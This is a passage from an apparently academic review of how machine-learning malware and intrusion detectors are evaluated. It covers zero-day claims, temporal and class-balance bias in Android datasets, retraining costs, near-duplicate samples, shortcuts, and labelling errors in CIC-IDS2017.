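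Artificial attacks make these two uses harder to tell apart. Zaro mentions work by Peppes and colleagues (2023), who produced "zero-day" samples with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to imitate the training data so closely that the other cannot distinguish the imitations from real data. They trained it on records of known malware, so each generated record may be new, but the method imitates known families. An evaluator should not count such samples as a new family without separate evidence that they behave like one.

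WannaCry was a zero-day in some senses of the term but not in others. Microsoft released a patch for supported versions of Windows in March, so WannaCry was not exploiting a zero-day flaw in May. A malware detector trained in April would have had no WannaCry samples, so for that detector it was a zero-day in the sense that its family was absent from the training data. A version later modified to evade a detector trained on WannaCry would be a zero-day only in the sense of a new variant. An attacker can also use an unpatched flaw to install ransomware that every detector has trained on. A file scanner might stop that attack without any information about the flaw.

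A claim to catch 90% of zero-day attacks can therefore mean three different things. A buyer could easily read it as protection against attacks on unpatched flaws, even if the vendor only modified some old samples and scanned them again.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Biggio and Roli end *Wild Patterns* with Donald Rumsfeld's distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Researchers originally developed machine learning for "closed-world problems", in which the possible states of the world and the available actions are all known in advance, so the algorithm only has to deal with known unknowns. For example, a spam filter's designer doesn't know whether the next email is spam, but does know the two possible answers and has examples of both. Biggio and Roli write that adversarial machine learning, by contrast, "often deals with unknown unknowns", such as zero-day attacks.

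They describe unknown unknowns in two ways that do not quite match. One description is "never-before-seen inputs that are largely different from known training data", which a detector may misclassify with high confidence. This depends on an item's distance from the training data, measured on the detector's features. They also describe unknown unknowns as unpredictable, which depends on what people could foresee. A port scan, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers, may be far from everything in the training data if the evaluator has withheld all port scans, but nobody would call port scans unpredictable. An attack that nobody foresaw may also produce traffic so similar to that of an old attack that the detector catches it by luck.

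A designer can only simulate an attack that they can describe, so modelling attacks "relies on known unknowns", as Biggio and Roli concede. They think the proactive cycle can reduce the danger from unknown unknowns, which they still call a primary open issue. An evaluator who withholds an attack family can test a detector on items that may be far from the training data, but not on items that nobody has foreseen.

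An attack on an unpatched flaw is only partly unknown to defenders. They expect this kind of attack because they know that software contains undiscovered flaws, even though they can't predict which flaw an attacker will use next. They can prepare by, for example, limiting what each program may access.

### Learning by resemblance

Well before *Wild Patterns*, researchers disagreed about whether learned detectors could be expected to find new kinds of attack. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that learning algorithms are much better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A shop's recommendation system typically succeeds because it only has to find products similar to those a customer has bought. Many intrusion detection researchers instead trained a model on normal traffic and hoped that whatever did not fit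 would be an attack. This is harder because the training data must cover normal behaviour nearly completely, and real network traffic varies too much for that. Errors also take up analysts' time, since they have to investigate every alarm. Sommer and Paxson thought that learning was probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks.

Biggio and Roli point out that parts of the feature space contain almost no training items, and that a training algorithm can assign such a region to any class without noticeably increasing its training error. A detector trained on labelled attacks therefore classifies a new attack in such a region almost arbitrarily. Anomaly detection, the approach behind Kitsune, avoids this by modelling only harmless items, so the designer does not have to foresee the attack.

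Open-set recognition is a compromise between the two. An ordinary classifier has to assign every input to one of its known classes, even if the input resembles none of them, while an open-set classifier can also reject the input as unfamiliar. The simplest version rejects an input if the classifier's highest probability is below a set minimum. Suppose a detector gives a network flow a 40% probability of being harmless, 35% of being a server-overload attack and 25% of being a port scan. An ordinary classifier would label the flow harmless, the most probable class. An open-set classifier with a minimum of 60% would reject it and could pass it to an analyst.

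Zaro tested a detector of this type, which raises an alarm if an attack class wins or if the harmless class wins with too low a probability. At the chosen threshold, it flagged exactly the same share of attacks as the simpler score 1 − P(harmless). Both methods raised an alarm whenever an attack class won, and when the harmless class won, both depended only on its probability. This form of rejection therefore added nothing beyond a measure of doubt that the flow was harmless, and it did not solve the problem of unseen families. Zaro notes that stronger open-set methods exist.

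More direct methods reject items that lie far from all training data in feature space, regardless of the classifier's confidence. They can catch confident mistakes in regions without training data, which a minimum probability cannot. However, Biggio and Roli explain that a tighter boundary around the known classes also rejects more legitimate items. An unfamiliar item may be harmless, and on most networks new software updates are far more common than new attacks.

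A limit on false alarms makes this worse. If a detector trained only on harmless traffic may flag at most 1% of harmless flows, an attack has to look stranger than about 99% of them to be flagged. Harmless traffic includes many odd flows, so the detector can miss an attack that is quite unusual. Two such detectors in Zaro's experiments missed most of the attacks for this reason, even though they ranked the attacks as stranger than most harmless traffic.

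Biggio and Roli note that no learning algorithm can separate an attack from legitimate items if their features are indistinguishable. The byte-frequency detector has this problem with reordered packets. A different algorithm would not solve this, but a feature that records byte order might.

Sommer and Paxson's argument mostly holds despite these replies. Anomaly detection still works by resemblance, but it compares new items with past harmless traffic instead of past attacks. It can therefore catch attacks nobody foresaw, which is an advantage over signatures. But it catches them only if they look unusual on features chosen in advance, and only if analysts can handle the false alarms.

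### What withholding an attack achieves

To simulate novelty, evaluators usually remove an attack family from the training data, retrain the detector and measure how much of the family it catches. The family is then new to the detector, but the evaluator already has labelled examples of it. Such tests can therefore include only attacks that somebody has noticed. If some attacks escape notice because they resemble normal activity, the test will underrepresent them, and the detector could do worst on those attacks.

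The detector's designer may also know about the attack family withheld from training. Someone familiar with port scans will probably include the number of ports contacted among the features, and that feature remains after port scans are removed from the training data. The result still measures how well the model generalises, but a designer who had never heard of port scans might have built a worse detector. This prior knowledge is almost unavoidable with public datasets, because anyone can look up the list of attacks.

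An attack family is no longer withheld once the detector's results on it influence a decision about the detector. Suppose a designer trains five versions, tests each on the withheld family and keeps the best one. None of the five trained on the family, but the designer used it to choose between them. One of Zaro's results shows how large the effect could be. Across five training runs that differed only in their random choices, a neural network caught 88.2% of a withheld botnet family (traffic from infected machines under an attacker's control) in one run and none of it in the other four. Zaro reports the average, 17.6%. A designer who picked the best run after seeing these results could truthfully say that it had not trained on botnet traffic, but the 88.2% would still be badly misleading.

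The same thing happens with thresholds, features and stopping times, and with unrecorded decisions such as abandoning a model after a disappointing result. Zaro avoids part of the problem by setting each threshold on harmless traffic alone, so the withheld family doesn't influence it. Once the designer has used a family's result to make a decision, the next unbiased measurement needs a different withheld family. The supply of these families is limited, so hiding test attacks from the designer keeps them useful for longer.

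### What a guarantee covers

A mathematical proof might seem to offer a way out, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried. An ordinary evasion test shows only that the attacks in the test failed. A formal guarantee has the form

for every x′ in B(x), the detector flags x′,

where x is a particular malicious item and B(x) is a precisely defined set of altered versions of it. The set may contain more versions than anyone could ever test one at a time.

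Zaro obtained guarantees of this form for two detectors made of many decision trees. The set B(x) allowed changes to the 42 of 82 features that an attacker could influence through their own traffic. At the main setting, an attacker could at most roughly double a typical feature. Whole numbers had to stay whole, and an average had to stay between its minimum and its maximum. A solver then searched the set for any point that the detector would let pass, and the flow counted as certified if the solver proved that there was none. The solver certified at least 99.8% of the sampled attack flows for one detector and, after rounding, 100.0% for the other.

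Zaro retrained the same two types of detector, leaving out one attack family at a time, and the detectors missed on average 24% and 60% of the omitted family. The two results are compatible because B(x) contains only points near a known attack x, and a new family can be far from all known attacks. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who changes one of the 40 frozen features, such as the server's responses. It may, however, cover points in B(x) that don't correspond to any traffic a real machine could send.

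A larger B(x) would cover more attacks, but the designer must still decide in advance which changes an attacker might make. A set of every possible malicious item would also cover unanticipated attacks. However, the designer would need an exact rule for separating malicious items from harmless ones to define that set, and could then use the rule itself as the detector.

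## How do random splits hide the effects of time and class balance?

K-fold cross-validation relies on stationarity, which means that future items follow the same distribution as the collected ones. This includes both what malicious and harmless items look like and how common each kind is. A spam filter could score well on all ten folds of a 2004 collection and still fail a year later on image spam.

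Biggio and colleagues argue that future data can't be assumed to follow the same distribution as past data when an intelligent opponent adapts. Deploying a spam filter gives spammers a reason to change their messages, so deployment helps make future messages differ from those used to test the filter. The designer can't predict the number or kinds of future attacks, and reshuffling old data can't add attacks that the data don't contain.

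Data also change when nobody is reacting to a particular detector. Android gains new functions, developers change their habits, and new malware families replace old ones. Machine learning researchers call such changes concept drift. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways in which evaluations of malware detectors hide its effects. Temporal bias arises when the order of the data is unrealistic, for example when a detector is trained on newer items than it is tested on. Spatial bias arises when the share of malware in the data is unrealistic.

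### Training on the future

Temporal bias matters mainly because malware comes in families. Malware writers reuse code, so a detector trained on a few members of a family can often recognise the rest. Suppose a new family appears in July, and a collection covering the whole year contains 200 samples of it. In ten-fold cross-validation, each detector trains on about 180 of these and is tested on the other 20. A detector put into use on 1 July would have trained on none of them. Cross-validation therefore tests detectors on most new families as if they were known attacks.

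In *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?*, Allix, Bissyandé and Klein (2015) found that training Android malware detectors on a random selection of known malware, as many published evaluations did, "yields significantly biased results".

Labels also have dates, because antivirus products sometimes pass a new malicious file at first and flag it months later. A researcher who trains on files from March with labels from the following year assumes that someone could have recognised all of March's malware in March. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) compares three ways of measuring performance that differ in how far they account for the dates of files and labels. Cross-validation and a test that put only the files in time order both gave a detection rate of 92% at a 1% false-positive rate. The result changed when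 training also used only the labels available at the time. Shuffling the files therefore does not always inflate the score, and hindsight in the labels can still affect a test that orders only the files.

Temporal bias can also arise when the malicious and harmless items come from different periods. For example, a researcher might combine a 2013 malware archive with harmless apps downloaded in 2016. The newer apps use Android functions that did not exist in 2013, so a detector could separate the two groups by app age.

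### Too much malware in the test

A test with too much malware inflates precision, because precision depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector catches half of all malware and flags 3% of harmless apps. On 1,000 malicious and 9,000 harmless apps, it raises 500 true alarms and 270 false ones, for a precision of 65% and an F1 of 0.56. If the evaluator discards all but 111 of the harmless apps, malware makes up 90% of the test, and only about three false alarms remain. Precision rises to 99% and F1 to 0.67, although the detector and both its error rates have not changed.

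An evaluator therefore needs to know how common malware is where the detector will work, and estimates vary even for Android. Pendlebury and colleagues cite figures of about 6% from a security company, 8% from a measurement study and 6–10% from Google. In AndroZoo, a public research collection of millions of Android apps, the share was 18.8%. They chose 10%. The right figure differs between settings, and malware can be the majority, as it is among downloads of desktop software.

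The designer can, however, choose the share of malware in the training data. Training on a larger share makes a detector more likely to flag examples, so it catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. This trade-off can be sensible as long as the test data still has a realistic share of malware.

### Three constraints and one number

TESSERACT is both the title of the study and the name of the group's free evaluation software. It enforces three constraints:

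1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the malicious and harmless items must come from the same stretch of time.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its estimated share in real use.

Pendlebury and colleagues credit Allix and Miller with the first constraint and add the other two.

A time-ordered test produces a separate score for each month, and the group summarises these scores as the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k, and there are N months, then

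AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 in four successive months. The three pairs average 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60, so the AUT is 2.20 / 3, or about 0.73. A detector that scored 1 every month would have an AUT of 1.

The AUT is nearly an ordinary average, except that the first and last months count half as much as the others. It doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. A detector with monthly scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would also get 0.73, though most buyers would prefer its rising scores. The formula also doesn't account for how many apps each month contains, so a month with very few can distort the result. Readers therefore need the monthly scores as well as the AUT.

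### Five years of Android apps

The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), covers 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The researchers counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest. They tested two detectors that use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. DREBIN adds up a weight for each feature, while DeepDrebin is a neural network. In the realistic test, both detectors trained on apps from 2014 and classified apps from the next four years without being updated.

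The table gives their F1 scores when the malware share was the same in training and testing.

| Split | Malware share | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2018 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2018 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Correcting only the time order or only the malware share still leaves scores of 0.80 or more. Correcting both lowers them to less than half of the 0.98 at the top of the table. An evaluator who corrects one problem and still sees a good score could easily conclude that the other doesn't matter.

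The original study found a similar drop on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. With 10% malware, DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.91 in cross-validation to 0.58 in the time-ordered test. The F1 of MaMaDroid, a detector based on which functions call which others, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

Taking the malicious and harmless apps from different periods had less predictable effects. In the original study, DREBIN scored 0.77 this way, compared with 0.58 in the realistic test. In the extended study, it scored 0.30, compared with 0.47. A detector that has learned to tell old apps from new ones may do well or badly depending on which periods the test combines, so even a low score on such a test is uninformative.

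The gap between 0.85 and 0.47 has more than one cause, though. Cross-validation trained each detector on about 233,000 apps from all five years, while the time-ordered test used fewer than 60,000 from a single year for training. Some of the advantage may come from having more data, or more recent data, rather than from training on future apps. Kan and colleagues also retrained both detectors every month on all apps up to that point, which gave an AUT of 0.79 for DREBIN and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. Both figures are close to the cross-validation scores, even though neither detector trained on future apps. In this dataset, cross-validation gave a fair estimate of how well a detector performs when its owners label every new app and retrain monthly, but greatly overstated the performance of one that is never retrained.

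Without retraining, the AUT over 48 months was 0.50 for DREBIN and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. DREBIN scored 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. DeepDrebin did slightly better in the second year, at 0.55, and slightly worse in the other years. The original study had suggested that neural networks age better, but its test covered only two years, and the advantage disappeared over four. Most of the errors were missed malware. DREBIN missed 13,251 malicious apps in the four years and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones.

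TESSERACT can also tune the malware share in the training data. It holds back the last months of the training period, trains on the rest with different shares, and keeps the one with the best AUT on the held-back months, subject to a limit on errors. For DREBIN it chose 55%, which raised the four-year AUT only from 0.50 to 0.51. Missed malware fell to 10,409 apps, but false alarms rose almost fourfold to 12,053. A 20% share raised DeepDrebin's AUT more, from 0.49 to 0.53.

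### Slower change in Windows and PDF files

Kan and colleagues found much weaker effects outside Android. For Windows programs they used EMBER, the predecessor of the EMBER2024 dataset, with 255,499 harmless and 148,231 malicious files from 2017 and 2018. A detector trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its score fell after January 2018 and then levelled off. But EMBER's creators deliberately put malware that was harder to detect into the 2018 data, so their choice of files explains some of the decline.

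For PDF documents, the group used Hidost, a 2012 collection of about 1.5 million harmless and 102,234 malicious files. A detector trained on four weeks of data had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that PDF features may be more stable because the format changes little and many attacks rely on embedded scripts, but they acknowledge that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear. DREBIN still scored about 0.75 in its first three months, so a ten-week test would have missed most of its decline too.

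The same caution applies to the EMBER2024 test by Joyce and colleagues, which trains on older files and tests on newer ones but covers only the twelve weeks after training. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of Windows or PDF files that are malware, so all these tests use the share in their datasets.

### Newer and larger collections

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the Android evidence by several years. They collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 because AndroZoo had no valid entries for it. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year as an easy test. The best of the four on that test, a LightGBM model, had an F1 of 0.97 there, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from about 2% to 51% and then 64%. The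 share of harmless apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a security team watching only false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute this to drift, but class balance may have contributed. They wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps in every year but could not find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A smaller share of malware lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if the detector is no worse. The missed-malware figures don't depend on class balance, so they are better evidence of drift than the F1 scores. Aiming for an even balance also breaks TESSERACT's third constraint. Haque and colleagues defend this choice because it brings in more malware families and makes the dataset harder. That is a reasonable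 aim for research, but a company can't use the results to estimate the precision it would likely get.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested whether a detector stays accurate for longer when it is given more than an app's code and declarations. They describe 858,859 apps from the same years by features read from the files, by behaviour recorded while the app ran in an isolated test system, and by the pattern of calls between its functions. They chose the file features using only the 2013 training data, to keep later knowledge out. With the file features, detectors trained on 2013 data scored well on 2014 apps, but their scores then fell much as LAMDA's had. A LightGBM model's score fell from 0.92 in 2014 to 0.40 for 2016–2017 and 0.36 for 2018–2025.

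Combining the three descriptions raised the last figure to 0.48. However, Kamol and colleagues chose the best combination for each model and period after seeing the test scores, so some of that gain may be luck. They also had one detector for each description classify every app. The three detectors agreed well in 2014, but by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict. A security team could measure such disagreement without labels and treat a rise as a possible sign that its detectors are out of date.

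### Lucky splits and doubtful dates

A time-ordered test can still mislead, because its result depends on which year separates the training data from the test data. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) calls this temporal luck. Chow and colleagues used the same 259,230 apps as Kan and colleagues, but trained detectors on each year in turn and tested them on the next. The table gives the AUT for DREBIN and MalScan, a detector based on function calls.

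| Train | Test | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A researcher who used only the most recent split would have preferred MalScan, which did far worse in the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over all such splits. DREBIN has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while MalScan has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

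A detector's score still depends on the dataset, even after averaging over splits. DREBIN's mean AUT over the same years was 0.88 on APIGraph, another collection that satisfies all three of TESSERACT's constraints. The two collections differ in the app markets they drew on and in how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware, among other things.

The dates themselves may be wrong. Kan and colleagues dated each app by a timestamp inside its code file. Attackers can easily change this timestamp, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Kan and colleagues checked about 25,000 apps, and the timestamp always matched the date the app first appeared on VirusTotal. But when Chow and colleagues compared VirusTotal's dates with the Google Play upload dates of some 430,000 apps, VirusTotal's dates tracked the uploads little better than random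 dates would have.

Sorting samples by creation date can misrepresent an app market even when the dates are correct, because old malware keeps circulating. Chow and colleagues' industry partners confirmed that they still see samples years after their first appearance. If someone uploads a 2014 program again in 2018, a test sorted by creation date will place it in 2014. The 2018 test will then contain too few familiar attacks, and the detector will look worse than it would on a real market. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend publication dates for modelling what a market contains. Creation dates are more useful for studying how malware evolves.

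Few researchers follow all of this advice. *Impact of “TESSERACT”*, by McFadden, Kan and colleagues, counted 415 citations of the original study by September 2024. It found that 27 of the citing papers had removed both biases from their evaluations, 34 only temporal bias, and 17 only spatial bias.

### What retraining and rejection recover

A detector's owners can keep it current by retraining it regularly on recent items, but someone has to label those items first. Active learning reduces this work by having people label only the items that should help most. Kan and colleagues used the simplest version, uncertainty sampling. Each month the detector classified all new apps, analysts labelled a fixed share of them, choosing those it was least certain about, and the detector was retrained with these added.

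A detector can also reject doubtful items, as in open-set recognition, and quarantine them for a person to inspect. Kan and colleagues used Transcendent, which measures how well an item fits past examples of the class the detector assigned to it, and quarantines items that fit too poorly. The table shows what each approach required and achieved over the 48 months.

| Strategy | Apps that people must check | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, DeepDrebin |
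|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label 1% each month | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Label 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Reject doubtful apps | 29,391 (DREBIN), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half of the improvement that came from labelling all of them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller's group that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the new apps would take about half a day each month, and 10% would take about five days. Labelling all of them would take 52 working days a month, so the company would need more than twice as many people to do it.

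Rejection appears to be a poor use of inspectors' time here, because it sent them more apps than labelling 10% did and had a much lower AUT. Even that AUT is inflated, because it excludes the quarantined apps, which are the hardest to classify. Adjusting the malware share in training cut DREBIN's quarantine to 10,891 apps and raised its AUT slightly, to 0.56. Rejection can still hold back a suspicious app before anyone installs it, while retraining only helps with later apps. A growing quarantine also signals that the detector is ageing. A team could use both methods, and retrain on the labels that its inspectors assign to quarantined apps.

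A labelling budget does not guarantee a good result. In McNdroid, Kamol and colleagues tested two published methods for adapting to drift, with up to 400 labels a month. Using the file features, a method by Chen, Ding and Wagner scored 0.71 on apps from 2018 to 2025. CADE, which looks for items far from the centre of every known class, scored only 0.21. The LightGBM model scored higher than CADE, at 0.36, without any updates, but this comparison is rough because the underlying models differ.

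Retraining in practice would probably recover somewhat less than these experiments suggest. Kan and colleagues took each label from their finished dataset, so every label was available promptly and reflected antivirus verdicts that had already settled. Analysts looking at a month-old app would make more mistakes. Uncertainty sampling also skips new malware that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence, which may be the malware most useful for retraining. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data.

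### Drift is not evasion

A time-ordered split tests a detector on changes that have already happened. Some of those changes were deliberate, because malware writers were trying to get past the antivirus products and market checks of their day. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android program that scrambles its own manifest to avoid analysis. But the people who wrote the malware in Kan and colleagues' dataset were not responding to the DREBIN model that the group trained on apps from 2014, since it existed only in a laboratory. The test shows how well that model performs when apps change for other reasons. It does not include an attacker who has studied the model and is looking for its weak points.

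The direct attack on DREBIN by Pierazzi and colleagues took only minutes per app, so monthly retraining would not stop such an attack in the month it happened. A detector might also stay accurate for years only because it protects nothing attackers want, then fail quickly once a bank adopts it.

Some drift is unrelated to attackers. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones, especially in how their functions call each other. They think this reflects new Android functions and new ways of writing software. Haque and colleagues, however, attribute their low false-positive rates to harmless apps behaving consistently. Both can be true, because a harmless app can change a great deal without coming to resemble malware.

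Biggio and colleagues note that drift tests and security tests also have different aims. A drift test measures how quickly a detector recovers after the data change, while a security test, as part of the proactive cycle, is meant to find damaging attacks before deployment. Kan and colleagues describe a deliberate attack as an artificial, worst-case form of drift. They argue that researchers should remove temporal and spatial bias before evaluating defences against such attacks. Even without a deliberate attack, their DREBIN model caught on average only 39% of each month's malware over four years.

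## How can flaws in a dataset inflate a detector's score?

Putting the data in time order fixes only one kind of flaw. A dataset may also contain many copies of the same attack, traces of the collection method, or wrong labels. Any of these can give a detector a score that it won't match in real use.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Malware writers often release many slightly different copies of one program, and an attack tool with fixed settings produces nearly the same traffic every time. A random split scatters these copies across the training and test data. Suppose an evaluator randomly and independently assigns ten near-identical samples to five folds. When the evaluator tests one of them, the training data will contain none of the other nine only if they all landed in the test sample's fold. The probability of that is (1/5)⁹, or about one in two million. On average, 7.2 of the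 nine will be in the training data, and the detector can flag the test sample because it closely matches them.

Test items that nearly copy training items can greatly inflate a detector's score. If 80 of every 100 malicious test items have a near copy in the training data, and the detector catches all 80 and half of the other 20, its detection rate is 90% overall but 50% on attacks that are new to it.

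The usual remedy is to group related items and assign each group to a single fold. Exact copies are easy to find, but for near copies the evaluator must decide how similar two items must be to count as related. Deleting all repeats would go too far for some purposes, because real attackers also repeat themselves. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, cite an estimate that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, which suggests that about a third do not. Catching these repeats should count in a detector's favor, but not as evidence that it can catch new phishing emails.

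Repetition is especially common in network data because most public collections come from scripted attacks on a test network. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven popular collections in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* and found millions of near-duplicate flows. In one of them, CIC-IDS2017, every attempt to overload the web server requested the same page. As a result, the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in about 97% of these attack flows, and no harmless flow had a reply of that size.

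Researchers had used this traffic to test LUCID, a neural network that reads ten features from each of the first packets in a flow. Flood and colleagues compared LUCID with a random forest, a standard model made of many decision trees, using only three features per flow for the forest. Both were 99.7% accurate. LUCID may well be better on more varied traffic, but a test on this data can't show that.

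Copies can also undermine a test on unseen attack families. Singla and colleagues designed a method to adapt quickly to a new family. They trained a detector on eight attack families from UNSW-NB15, another popular collection, plus 100 samples from a set containing a ninth. When Flood and colleagues repeated the experiment, the method was 88.0% accurate and an ordinary neural network was 82.0% accurate. But many flows in the ninth family looked the same as flows in the other eight. After Flood and colleagues removed these flows and some suspiciously predictive features, the method scored 83.5%, and an ordinary network that had trained for longer scored 84.4%. They removed both at once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shared flows from that of the features.

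### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that separates the classes in a dataset but is unrelated to what makes an item malicious. If every attack in a dataset comes from one network address, a detector can score perfectly by learning the address. The same can happen if all the attacks took place on a Tuesday, or if the malicious and harmless files went through different tools.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, a collection used in Android malware research, come from Google Play. But about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus products flag come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

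To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets. They then made a second dataset by replacing the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained and tested a simple linear model on each dataset, using the features of DREBIN and of another detector, OPSEQS.

| | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
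|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN, detection rate | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS, detection rate | 88.3% | 73.4% |

One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the model had partly learned to recognise which shop an app came from. The drop may also have occurred because malware that got past Google's checks is harder to distinguish from ordinary apps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Most of the difference did not show up in accuracy.

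Laboratory networks also introduce shortcuts into datasets. Arp and colleagues re-examined a recording that Mirsky and colleagues had used to test Kitsune, their intrusion detector for small devices. It contains 119 minutes of traffic from three PCs and nine internet-connected devices, and an infection with the Mirai botnet begins after 74 minutes. At that point the number of packets jumps and all the harmless traffic seems to stop. Arp and colleagues built a detector that only counted packets over ten-second windows and raised an alarm if the count was unusual. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, while Kitsune, which uses 115 features and layers of autoencoders, caught 88.2%. Packet counting would probably miss a quiet intruder on a busy network, but this recording was too easy to show whether Kitsune's complexity was useful.

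A shortcut can distort robustness tests as well. In UNSW-NB15, protocol and time-to-live features separate attacks from harmless flows with 98% accuracy. The time-to-live value limits how many times machines can forward a packet. Flood and colleagues attribute this accuracy to how the test network was built. They found that an evasion attack that changed little besides these features fooled every model they tried. A published attack that used the gradients of one neural network fooled other networks only 79% of the time and decision trees 17% of the time. Both attacks changed feature values, not real traffic. The gradient attack may still be stronger on better data, but researchers can't test that with UNSW-NB15.

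Flood and colleagues look for shortcuts by training a model on one feature at a time. If the model does very well with a single feature, someone has to work out whether that feature is connected to how the attack works. The answer can depend on the setting. For example, the time of day is a reasonable feature if a network has daily rhythms, but not if the experimenters ran all their attacks in the afternoon.

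### The repeated repair of CIC-IDS2017

Researchers have audited CIC-IDS2017 more closely than most datasets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days in July 2017, running real attack tools alongside software that imitated ordinary users. The institute's program, CICFlowMeter, turned the packets into about 2.8 million flows. By March 2024, the paper that introduced the dataset had 3,264 citations.

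Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined CICFlowMeter's code and the raw packets. Under TCP, the protocol most internet connections use, a connection normally ends once both sides have sent a closing packet. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first closing packet, so the last few packets became a separate flow with the same label. These leftovers made up 25.9% of all flows, and about half of the flows in several attack classes. They contained no part of the attack itself, but a random forest learned to identify which attack they came from using details such as the length of the packet headers.

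The labels were also unreliable. The institute had labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during a given period as an attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. For example, the botnet's controller had refused two out of three connections from infected machines. The largest attack class, with 230,124 flows, came from a tool meant to tie up a web server by holding connections open. The version used sent the server requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective, and relabelling the flows cannot fix that.

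Engelen and colleagues repaired the connections, then gave the label "attempted" to attack flows in which the attacker had sent no data. They counted these flows as harmless in their tests. The table gives the F1 score of a random forest on a random quarter of each version of the dataset.

| Class | Original | Connections repaired | Failed attacks counted as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
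| Guessing web passwords | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Injecting scripts into web pages | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

None of this shows in the average because the affected classes are so small. The original data contain 1,956 botnet flows, so a detector that missed every one would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The script-injection scores are unreliable because only 27 such flows remained in the final version.

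The errors had lowered these class scores, but the scores were still misleading. In the original data, the random forest recognised botnet traffic partly by reset packets, which can mark a refused connection. In the final version, the absence of reset packets became an important sign of botnet traffic, so some of the 0.99 may still come from telling completed connections from refused ones. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector which judges each flow separately cannot know that a refused connection belongs to an attack. That is fair, but the higher score is for a narrower task than a security team needs, because the team would also want to know about a computer that keeps trying to reach a botnet's controller.

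In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023) also found packets that were duplicated or out of order and attacks that were not labelled as attacks, including port scans. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported many further errors in this dataset and its 2018 successor, from the way the attacks were run to the documentation. They worked out the original labelling rules, corrected them and rebuilt the data.

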